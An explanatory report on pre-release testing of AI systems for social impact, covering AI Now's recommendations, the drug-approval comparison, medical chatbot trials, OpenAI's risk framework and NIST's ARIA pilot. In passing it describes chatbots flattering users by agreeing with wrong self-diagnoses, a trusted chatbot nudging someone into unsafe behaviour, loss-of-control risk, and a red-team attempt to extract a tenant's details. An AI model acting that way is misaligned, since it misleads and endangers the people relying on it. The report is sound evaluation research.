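# Testing AI systems for social impact before release: internal trials, company accountability and outside scrutiny

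## What is a pre-release trial, and why were companies asked to run one?

A pre-release trial of an AI system is a planned test, with stated questions and measures, that a company or an outside body completes before the system is released to the public. Software firms routinely check that their products run without faults, but the trials discussed here are meant to show how a system will affect the people and institutions around it. A hiring tool, for example, can run without faults and still rank women below equally qualified men.

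In October 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University founded by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, asked companies to run "rigorous pre-release trials" of their AI systems. The trials, the second of ten recommendations in *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), are meant to make sure that a system will not amplify bias and error arising from its training data (the examples from which a program learns), its algorithm or other design choices. The institute also asked companies to publish their methods, the assumptions behind them and the results, with version numbers so that the public record can be updated as the product changes and new findings come in.

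Campolo and colleagues give an example of unintended bias. A program that learns language from 1990s internet writing may pick up the stereotypes of the period and link "female" with "receptionist". If a school or an employer then relies on that program for decisions, it can reinforce old inequalities, and the designers may never find out.

The AI Now Institute's *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, an essay published with the report, gives the reasons for the request. One is that those who develop a system and profit from it should be responsible for leading its testing. Another is that in medicine, a new drug must pass scientific trials before sale and is monitored afterwards, because many people suffer if it goes wrong, while AI systems were entering courts, hospitals and schools without a comparable step. There was also no standard method for testing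 them. Whittaker said in the AI Now Institute's launch announcement (2017) that there was no agreed way to measure where the data came from or how an algorithm would affect people.

The institute put so much weight on publication because there was no established method for these trials. As long as no one has defined "rigorous", a company can call almost any test a trial. If it must show how it tested and what it assumed, other researchers can dispute its choices, and the institute expected standards to develop from these disputes. Publication also has to make up for the financial interest a company has in the results of trials it leads.

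The AI Now Institute conceded that testing "in a lab" may miss errors and blind spots even once the methods are standard. Its third recommendation therefore asked companies to keep monitoring a system after release, across different contexts and communities, again by open and academically rigorous methods. Where the stakes are high, it said, the experience of marginalised communities should have priority. Continued monitoring is needed partly because a system that once treated people fairly may begin to make errors as cultural assumptions shift. Many components are also general-purpose, so a firm can build another company's emotion detector into a product the detector's maker never imagined. The institute suggested that sellers of such components might license them for approved uses only. It also wanted companies to give experts from outside computer science a real say in decisions.

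### What a laboratory test misses

Both recommendations rest on an argument that Crawford and Calo (2016) had made a year earlier in the journal *Nature*. Hospitals and courts were already using AI systems, they wrote, but there was no agreed method for assessing the systems' lasting effects on people. In one of their examples, researchers trained a program to predict which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts such patients at high risk. The hospital automatically sent people with asthma to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the program's training records as needing further care. A tester would have had to know how the hospital worked to see the error, because comparing the program's predictions with the same records would have revealed little wrong.

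Chicago used algorithm-generated "heat maps" to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people without reducing crime. This harm came from what officers did with the output, so testing the program alone would not have revealed it.

Crawford and Calo thought the existing responses to such problems had some value but were insufficient. Under what they called "deploy and comply", a company releases a system first and makes corrections when the press or the government objects, as Google did in 2015 after its image software labelled a Black couple as gorillas. Designers who ask future users about their values do better, but they often assume the system will go ahead, which leaves little room for deciding against it. Thought experiments about driverless cars choosing whom to kill don't help with more ordinary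 questions, such as how safe a car should be before it goes on the road. Crawford and Calo also wanted a "social-systems analysis", in which researchers consider all the possible effects of a system on all parties, from its conception to its regulation.

Taken literally, that is a research programme with no end. A trial has to finish, so its designers must choose which questions to ask, and Campolo and colleagues chose bias and error. That choice leaves out much of what Crawford and Calo cared about. For instance, they asked how an app that tells physicians whether patients are taking their pills changes the doctor-patient relationship.

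By December 2018 the institute had sharpened its complaint, with Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) arguing in *AI Now Report 2018* that companies were in effect testing their systems on live populations, meaning people who encounter a system in ordinary life and have not agreed to take part in a test. That March, a self-driving Uber car had struck and killed a woman in suburban Phoenix after the company disabled its automatic braking for dangerous situations. Reporters had obtained internal IBM documents describing "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from Watson for Oncology, a cancer adviser then on trial in hospitals. The education company Pearson had inserted psychological messages into a commercial learning program to see how 9,000 students would respond, without telling the students, their parents or their teachers.

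Whittaker and colleagues objected to the lack of notice, consent and accountability for failures. Pearson's experiment tested whether students who saw encouraging messages attempted and completed more problems than those who did not. The method may have been sound, since the question and the measure were both clear, but the students had never agreed to take part.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

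Before an American drug maker may test a new compound on people, it must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. According to the AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, the application includes the study design, data from animal tests, the lead investigator's qualifications and an ethics board's approval. Clinical trials then follow the study design. The company and the FDA agree on "end points", the outcomes that will count as success, and sometimes on a substitute that can be measured sooner, such as tumour shrinkage instead of remission. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research body, describes a series of "approval gates" at which the developer bears the burden of proof.

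*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) traces the requirements that drugs be proven safe and effective to two disasters. Congress first required proof of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine called elixir of sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. It added proof that a drug works in 1962, after thalidomide, a remedy for morning sickness, caused life-threatening birth defects. In 2007 it required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals, and companies to share some of their data.

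The 2017 request has no real counterpart to the 1962 step. Campolo and colleagues wanted companies to look for harm, but did not ask them to prove that a system does any good. By 2024 the AI Now Institute considered evidence of benefit essential, because without it nobody can judge whether a system's benefits outweigh its harms.

The same history is relevant to the objection that no one yet knows how to test AI properly. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the 2024 project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If she is right, requiring trials would lead people to develop testing methods, so it would be a mistake to wait for a standard method first. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two opponents of licensing whom the institute quotes, warn that an approval regime for algorithms would bring technological stagnation.

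The AI Now Institute called an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. A drug stays the same after its trial, but developers keep updating an AI system and the data flowing through it change, so a trial result can go out of date. No one can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so it can't be tested for a single purpose the way a drug is tested against an illness. The institute concluded that drug-style approval suits finished applications best, and that developers of the underlying models should at least document them and their training data. The risk also falls on different people. Patients take a drug for their own benefit, but an employer uses a hiring tool on applicants who had no part in buying it.

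The largest difference is that the FDA can keep a drug off the market, while a company could ignore the 2017 request and release its product anyway. The FDA's influence drops markedly once a product is on sale.

The United States still has no such gate for AI models. An order that President Trump signed in mid-2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, concerns models with strong hacking abilities, and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*,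 nonetheless called the result a de facto licensing system, and noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published its framework. Either way, a security review of this sort is different from a trial for bias.

### Models, systems and kinds of test

In the pneumonia example, the model is the trained program that turns a patient's details into a prediction. The system is the larger product, which also includes the screen on which a doctor reads the prediction, the hospital's rules for acting on it and the doctors themselves. A wrong prediction about asthma harms nobody until the rest of the system acts on it.

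Evaluation is the broadest word for testing, and covers any measurement of how a model or system performs. Running the program on last year's patient records is an evaluation, though it doesn't test how doctors would use the program. In a trial, the hospital might decide in advance to count the high-risk patients whom the program recommends sending home, let a few doctors use it under supervision for three months, and only then decide on general use. Even where there is a strong regulator, testing can fall well short of a trial. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, examined 130 AI medical devices that the FDA approved between January 2015 and December 2020. For 97% of them, the only evaluation was retrospective, which the brief describes as much less credible.

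An audit is a check against a standard. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), which presents an audit procedure for use inside companies, follows the engineering body IEEE in defining an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software and the process of making it conform to the applicable rules, plans and specifications. An auditor can establish whether the program breaks a written hospital rule that no software may recommend discharging a high-risk patient, but if the hospital has no rule, the auditor has nothing to check against.

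An impact assessment is a written forecast, made before or during development, of whom a system will affect, how, and how badly. One could have helped Boston's school district, which used an algorithm to redesign school start times to improve students' health, cut busing costs and increase racial equity, then gave up the plan after a public outcry. Lower-income parents and parents of colour often had jobs with inflexible hours and might not have been able to pay for the extra childcare, Whittaker and colleagues report, and the district could have foreseen this without running the software.

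Any of these can be first-party, done by the developer, or third-party, done by a body independent of the developer. In a third-party evaluation in 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used Amazon's face recognition service to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members. Police departments were already using it. Raji and colleagues observe that outside audits tend to come after release, when a system has already harmed its users.

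### Accountability inside and outside a company

Publishing trial results does not by itself make a company accountable for them. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, for which the forum might be a parliament, a court or an audit office, but the definition also fits companies reasonably well. He includes the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency also falls short of accountability, because making a document public does not ensure that anyone scrutinises it.

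By this definition, a company that followed the 2017 recommendation exactly would be transparent but only loosely accountable. Researchers could read and criticise the results, and bad publicity is a kind of consequence, but no one could force the company to respond or to withhold the product.

Inside a company, Bovens describes the relationship as running along the chain of command, with middle managers serving as both actor and forum. A testing team explains its findings to a manager, who can question them and reward or discipline the team, and the manager answers to an executive. Everyone in the chain works for the organisation whose conduct is in question. The executives who decide whether a trial went well enough may also gain from an early release, and the patients or job applicants affected by the system have no place in the chain.

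Employees have a large advantage over outsiders in their access to AI systems. Raji and colleagues point out that external auditors can see only a model's outputs, while internal ones can examine training data and unfinished models. But internal auditors report mainly to their own colleagues. Whittaker and colleagues judged in 2018 that internal governance at most technology companies was failing to ensure accountability for AI. They proposed that companies answer to more people, with board seats for rank-and-file employees and freedom for third-party experts to audit important systems and publish what they find.

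## How does testing for social impact differ from technical safety evaluation?

In a technical safety evaluation, testers measure what an AI model can do or tends to do, mostly without ordinary users and often with just a set of questions. They might check whether a model can help someone write a computer virus, or how often its medical advice is wrong. In a social impact evaluation, they measure how a system affects people, groups and institutions. For a medical chatbot, that means finding out whether patients make better decisions with it, whether it serves some of them worse than others, and what happens to clinics when thousands of people consult it first. Testers usually need people and a setting, as well as the model, to measure these effects.

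### Three layers of testing

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into three layers, each of which takes in more context. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system itself, including its training data, filters and answers to test questions. At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system to learn whether it works in practice, for whom it works well, and whether users come to trust it too much. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on something larger, such as the labour market, public trust in the media or the way a single hospital provides care.

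Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, drew on safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to test each component separately and treat the combined results as a safety assessment of the whole system. This works badly where software and people interact freely, because parts that work properly on their own can still cause an accident together. Capability tests are essential, but they therefore aren't enough to establish whether an AI system is safe, which also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

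The layers don't correspond exactly to the two kinds of testing, because some social concerns can be tested without users. An evaluator can, for example, count stereotypes in a model's output or measure how much worse it performs in Swahili than in English. Weidinger and colleagues also say that the boundaries between layers are gradual and that work at all three can go on at once. Still, social impact evaluation depends far more on the human interaction and systemic layers, which researchers had neglected. When the group collected every relevant evaluation it knew of up to October 2023, most of those for social and ethical harms were at the capability layer. The group called the shortage at the other two layers a "context gap". Coverage was limited even for popular subjects. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% dealt with the link between occupations and two genders,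 and few looked at traits such as age, religion or disability.

### Wrong medical advice, layer by layer

At the capability layer, a tester checks for wrong medical advice by giving the model a written case and grading its answer. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built such a test from 100 real requests that physicians had sent to specialists and 1,000 variants of them. A panel of 29 physicians rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. In more than four-fifths of the severe errors, the model left out something the patient needed.

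Such scores depend partly on how the tester asks the question. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers tested OpenAI's consumer health product, launched in January 2026, on 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied the circumstances of each case in 16 ways, and in 52% of emergencies the product advised less urgent care than the patient needed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes how much of this failure is due to the models. In its first study, five leading models of early 2026 did 6.4 percentage points better when a case was presented as a patient's message than when it was presented in exam format. That study used 17 new cases, so it doesn't overturn the 52% figure, but it suggests that some of the measured failure can come from the test. Language models, not patients, drafted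 the messages under a doctor's direction.

Bean and colleagues tested models at the human interaction layer in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors helped write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain, according to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, the fullest account of the design, physicians agreed unanimously on the relevant conditions for each scenario and the right next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers then gave each of 1,298 people in Britain a scenario with symptoms, medical history and details of daily life, some of them irrelevant. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). A control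 group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine.

Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in at most 44.2%. The control group, which did not use chatbots, identified a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users did, in 47.0% of cases. The chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the next step.

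Participants often left out information the model needed. One described severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal but not where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion when the answer was gallstones. Participants could also miss a correct suggestion from the model. VentureBeat reports that 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition, but a far smaller share of participants gave one as their answer. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

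The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints two of the conversations, both from participants given the brain bleed scenario. One wrote of a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o recommended rest in a dark room. The other mentioned the same symptoms but wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o recommended going to the emergency room. Bean concluded that very small words make very big differences. However, a doctor would have asked whether the headache came on suddenly, and Bean thinks chatbots should ask such questions too, so that users don't have to know which details matter.

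Tests without human participants would have missed much of this. Simulated patients, played by a language model, identified a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, well above the human figure. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on multiple-choice exam questions than people did with the models' help, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Models that scored above 80% sometimes had users who scored below 20%. A capability test would have given some warning if it had covered the choice of next step as well as diagnosis, because the models alone chose the right next step only 56.3% of the time.

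Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that the high scores for the models alone are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. If so, part of the gap reflects the researchers' skill. Her objection doesn't affect the comparison between the chatbot users and the control group, which is the more worrying result. Ethan Goh of Stanford, a co-author of the NOHARM study, said in The Star that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented illness. This could change the result in either direction, because someone in real pain might take more care over the details or be less able to describe them.

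The three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the version in the trial and that, by its own figures, its newer models make far fewer mistakes on health questions and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions would help only if they were the right ones, and Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) give some reason for doubt in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They ran three models through four scripted consultations that began with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. Adding an instruction on how to handle a first contact eliminated these early recommendations, but the models still did not reliably draw out the decisive facts.

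Wu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, in a randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians working on the NOHARM cases. The physicians did better with the model than with conventional resources, but they often left out useful recommendations it had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. So some of the loss that Bean and colleagues observed also occurs with a much newer model and trained users. The improvement over conventional resources is new, but it may not carry over to the public, because doctors know what to tell a model and can recognise a good answer. A larger trial in China is closer to Bean's design. Its registration, Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, describes randomly assigning 6,360 laypeople to the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine.

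The systemic layer concerns what happens when much of a population gets its medical advice from AI. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of adults in a March 2026 poll were using AI for health information. A public health agency could once check a small set of leaflets before printing them, but nobody can check millions of individual answers, so the same subtle mistake can reach many people before anyone notices. Chatbots also answer less accurately and less consistently in languages other than English. People with little access to doctors, who could gain most from the advice, may therefore get the worst advice, and some may put off care they need.

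DeVerna and colleagues mostly describe these effects as risks, and there is less evidence that they have happened at scale than there is on individual users. Part of the difficulty is that trials are too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot dangerously reassures one user in a thousand, it affects ten thousand people among ten million users, but a trial as large as Bean's would include only about one of them. An evaluator would instead have to check, for instance, whether hospital records show patients with a certain illness arriving later than they used to, and such records exist only after release. Weidinger and colleagues suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies before release.

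### Bad results, comparisons and pass marks

The two kinds of testing differ in what counts as a bad result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company manages severe risks under Californian and European law, includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A chatbot that gave fatal advice to sixty people in sixty towns would do comparable harm, but this probably wouldn't count as a single incident. Scattered harm like this is a central concern in social impact evaluation, as is harm that falls mostly on one group. A lack of benefit can also be a bad result, as it was for Bean's participants, who would have done as well or better without the chatbot.

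The two kinds of testing also differ in what testers compare the result with. For dangerous capabilities, the usual comparison is with what a malicious person could manage anyway. OpenAI places a model in its middle tier for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For social effects, the comparison is with whatever people would otherwise do, and the conclusion can depend on which alternative testers choose. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of their cases. Even their worst model did better than that, which may matter to someone who can't see a doctor, but a patient with a good clinic nearby would want to know how the model compares with the clinic.

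The two kinds of testing also need different expertise. A test for dangerous capabilities needs people who understand weapons or hacking and can draw out a model's full abilities. A trial like Bean's needs clinicians to write the cases, researchers who know how to run experiments on people, and members of the public. None of these groups can replace the others. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbot answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings clearly separated the better models from the weaker ones, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. With ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. The sample was tiny and young, but the study illustrates why a company can't rely on user satisfaction to detect bad advice, or on doctors to judge whether patients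 can follow good advice.

A pass mark is easier to set for a dangerous capability than for social impact, because almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance suggests that a model may have reached a higher risk tier. But it calls the final decision a "holistic judgment", and it treats any one measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to make the model perform better.

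Social effects are harder to reduce to one number. A medical chatbot might help most of its users but delay treatment for a minority, and a good average would hide this. Johnson (2026) argues for a similar reason in *Measuring the Machine* that evaluators should report distributions rather than single verdicts. There may also be no agreed standard to measure against. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how well Australia could withstand harm from advanced AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They found plenty of indicators but could not say what level would be adequate.

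A company could still set some pass marks before a trial. For example, it could require that people using its medical chatbot identify their condition at least as often as people using a search engine, in every language the chatbot offers. All three models in Bean's trial would have failed. The company would still have to make value judgements about which outcomes and groups to include, but Weidinger and colleagues say the same of any judgement that a system is "safe enough".

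### Which risks companies and governments test for

Official documents have sometimes covered both kinds of testing. In September 2023, the White House announced that eight companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, had promised internal and external "security testing" of their AI systems before release. The announcement says this testing guards against risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, as well as AI's "broader societal effects". The companies also promised to report publicly on effects on fairness and bias, and to research discrimination and privacy.

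The commitment on testing does not specify which societal effects to test for or how to measure them, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken that part of the commitment. It is easier to design tests for security, and later schemes, such as the voluntary federal review of 2026, have concentrated on it.

OpenAI's framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. If the remaining risk in any of these categories is too high, OpenAI does not release the model until it has reduced that risk. The list does not include bias, privacy or everyday medical errors. OpenAI can test for these elsewhere, but the rule would not block the release of a chatbot that left patients worse off than a search engine.

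Harmful manipulation comes closest to a social effect, and OpenAI treats it differently from the other risks it considers. The company says that its approach is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may deal with the problem better than testing models beforehand. It had already removed persuasion from its older Preparedness Framework for severe risks in April 2025, leaving biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the tracked categories. Other developers have drawn similar boundaries. Gandhi and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, even though Microsoft and Google DeepMind acknowledge that harm depends on how a system interacts with people and society.

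### Where the two kinds of testing overlap

Some researchers would object that the line between the two is artificial. A security team may worry that a foreign government will use a model to spread propaganda, while a social scientist may worry that the same model is gradually changing its users' opinions, but both want to know how well it persuades. Testers can measure flattery with a technical test, such as giving a model a hundred wrong self-diagnoses and counting how often it agrees, but the reason to care is that a patient might believe it. Emotional reliance also raises both concerns, since a person who depends on a chatbot for company may be easier to manipulate. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that becomes someone's trusted partner and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour.

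Technical safety and social impact testing overlap, and it would be a mistake to restrict each topic to one team. But two tests on the same topic can produce different evidence. The count of wrong self-diagnoses measures how the model behaves in a scripted conversation, not how many patients would believe it or cancel an appointment because of it. Such measurements differed widely in Bean's trial, with 94.9% for the models alone, 60.7% for simulated patients and at most 34.5% for real people. Reliance is even harder to infer from a script, because it may develop only over weeks or months of use.

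OpenAI's preference for monitoring manipulation after release makes most sense for influence operations, where the harm comes from a coordinated campaign that testers can't easily stage in advance. It is less convincing for flattery and emotional reliance. A company could give an unreleased chatbot to a few hundred volunteers and an older version to a comparison group, then see after two months whether more people in one group had become dependent or had stopped checking what they were told.

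## What would a trial for social impact involve?

Before recruiting volunteers, the designers of a trial have to decide which effects to test for. There is no official standard for this, but *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) suggests categories based on workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. The paper concentrates on measurable harms.

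### Choosing what to measure

The workshops produced two lists. One has seven dimensions that evaluators can examine in a generative AI model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

| Dimension | What evaluators can measure | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Whether the model links a group with certain jobs, traits or feelings | A test may flag a true statement, such as a high rate of lactose intolerance in a population |
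| Sensitive content and cultural values | How often the model produces hate speech, threats or material that offends in a given culture | Scoring tools tend to flag harmless mentions of identity and miss coded insults |
| Unequal performance | Accuracy for each language, accent or group separately | Small groups supply too little data for a firm result |
| Environmental cost | Energy use and carbon emissions | Experts disagree about what to count |
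| Privacy | Whether the model repeats personal details from its training data | Evaluators may need the private data to confirm a leak |
| Financial cost | The price of training and running the model | Estimates often leave out human labour |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay, breaks and psychological support for people who label data or review violent material | Outsourcing hides working conditions, and workers in insecure jobs may not report them |

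Bias and unequal performance are different faults, though people often call both "bias". A model that always makes the nurse in a story a woman is biased in what it depicts. One that answers correctly in English but wrongly in Swahili performs unequally, even if it never writes anything insulting. To assess labour, an evaluator needs contracts and pay records, because questioning a model won't reveal what its moderators earn.

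The other list covers effects that depend on how people use a system, under five headings: trust and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. Trust and autonomy, for example, includes people relying too heavily on a model's output, and Solaiman and colleagues suggest repeating the same survey over time to see whether trust changes. Fewer ready-made tests exist for these effects than for the seven dimensions, especially for slow effects such as changes in the job market.

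*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) explains how the lists fit together. Results on the seven dimensions, such as a stereotype found in a model's output, are signs of possible harm. To establish whether the stereotype leads to discrimination, someone has to study the model in use.

No single trial could cover both lists, so the designers have to choose. Suppose a city council wants to offer a chatbot that helps people claim housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The council is buying the underlying model, so it can ask the supplier about energy use and moderators' pay. Its own trial should concentrate on what could go wrong for claimants. The chatbot might work worse in some languages, reveal one person's details to another, or give answers that sound so certain that people stop checking their claims.

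### Turning a concern into a measure

Suppose a councillor worries that the chatbot will be unfair to people who don't speak much English. Nobody can test for this until the council decides what "unfair" means.

It might start with the outcome that matters most to a claimant, getting the right amount of money. It could measure the share of people whose finished claim contains a serious error, meaning one that would change the payment or lead the council to refuse the claim. Benefits officers would check each claim without knowing which language the person had used or whether the chatbot had helped. The council would also have to choose which groups to compare. If Bengali is the city's second most common language, these could be people who prefer Bengali and people who prefer English.

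The chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate for the form the council uses now. If 16% of Bengali speakers make a serious error with the chatbot, even more may make one with the form. The trial therefore needs people who use the existing form, in both languages.

Lastly, the council has to set limits. It might require that the error rate for Bengali speakers be at most five percentage points above the rate for English speakers, and that neither group do worse than it does with the form. The five-point figure is a value judgement, and claimants might well argue for a lower one.

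The council should write all this down before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who has spent a year on the chatbot will be tempted to decide that a gap of seven points is small, or to switch to a measure on which the chatbot does better. Even honest researchers who test twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about one "finding" from chance alone. Drug trials name a main outcome in advance for this reason, and the council could do the same.

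Some concerns have several parts, and the result depends on how evaluators combine them. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing a broad concept as a tree, with the raw data at the tips and a stated rule for combining scores at each fork. In one of its illustrations, one part of the concept has scores of 1 and 3, and another has 2 and 2. Averaging gives both parts a 2, but taking the highest score gives the first a 3 and the second a 2. Evaluators should therefore also choose and publish this rule in advance.

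### Desk review, scripted tests and red teaming

The cheapest step is a desk review, in which staff look for possible problems without running the system. For the housing chatbot, they would read the benefit rules, the supplier's documents and past complaints about the form, and talk to advisers who help people with claims. They might learn that the supplier has never tested the model in Bengali, or that the rules change every spring and nobody has agreed to update the chatbot. A desk review can reveal a reason not to build the system at all, though it can't show how often a problem will occur.

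The next method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The council could write 300 questions about eligibility, put them to the chatbot in both languages and count the mistakes. This would show whether the chatbot can state the rules correctly. In red teaming, testers try to cause a failure, perhaps by pretending to be a landlord who wants a tenant's details. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often ordinary claimants would encounter it, because they aren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

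The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combined scripted tests, red teaming and ordinary use in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications were chatbots for three tasks: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals and planning trips.

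These harmless tasks stood in for more serious ones. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) compares a chatbot that keeps a plot twist secret to one that withholds information about dangerous biological materials. A meal planner that ignores someone's allergy stands for a product that works badly for certain groups or languages. Stand-ins let NIST reuse its tests and avoid handling real personal data, but they only loosely resemble the serious tasks. The planned pilot was entirely in English, and a meal planner's success with a nut allergy is weak evidence that a product will work in Bengali.

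Each application went through the same three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST gave it a short script of prompts. The meal planner's script had only eight, including requests for Fourth of July hamburgers for a person with coeliac disease and for eight people. In red teaming, people tried to make the applications break their rules, for example by getting the trip planner to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the applications for ordinary purposes, such as planning a meal around their own diet, then filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal.

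The same product scored differently at each level of testing. NIST (2025) published example risk scores out of a maximum of 10, where higher is worse. One meal planner scored 6.30 in scripted model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing with ordinary users. A television chatbot showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.29, 3.55 and 4.29. These differences are only rough, because the levels don't use exactly the same questions and eight prompts are very few. Still, anyone who had run only the scripted test would have worried about the meal planner and been fairly relaxed about the television chatbot.

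The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three level scores. Averaging them would have lowered the meal planner's score from 6.30 to about 4.2. NIST warns against comparing the example applications with one another, because each had a different task.

The conversations were harder to judge than their subject matter suggests. Annotators labelled 508 of them. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they could not decide in 111. Agreeing on what counts as a demeaning reply will probably be harder than agreeing on what counts as a spoiler. The pilot also lacked the kind of comparison the council needs. Testers used an application in every session, so NIST could not tell whether people would have planned better meals with a cookbook. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for organisations planning ARIA-style evaluations.

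Anyone aged 18 or over and living in the United States could join a public red-teaming exercise linked to the pilot. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to attack three language models in autumn 2024. It argues for opening up the work because a company's own red team tends to look for the harms its developers have already listed. A later exercise with Singapore's government looked for bias in nine countries and languages, and its results helped the organisers build new benchmarks. This suggests that the council should include Bengali-speaking tenants among its testers, since they are more likely than a security specialist to notice that the chatbot is rude to elders.

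Red teaming is poorly defined, and more testers won't fix that. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviews how people use the term and finds no agreement on what a red team should attack, how, or what should happen afterwards. It concludes that offering red teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". A company can truthfully announce that it has red-teamed a product even if five employees spent only an afternoon on it. The announcement is informative only if the company also says who took part, what they tried and how often they succeeded.

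### Simulated users and recruited people

As a step between scripted tests and trials with real people, evaluators can use simulated users. They instruct a second language model to play, say, a cleaner with irregular hours whose adult son lives at home, and let it talk to the chatbot. The council could run ten thousand such conversations overnight, varying one detail at a time to find faults that occur only in certain households. The resulting error rate would not be a reliable forecast, however. Simulated patients did much better than real people in Bean's medical trial, and simulated claimants may write too clearly and remember too much.

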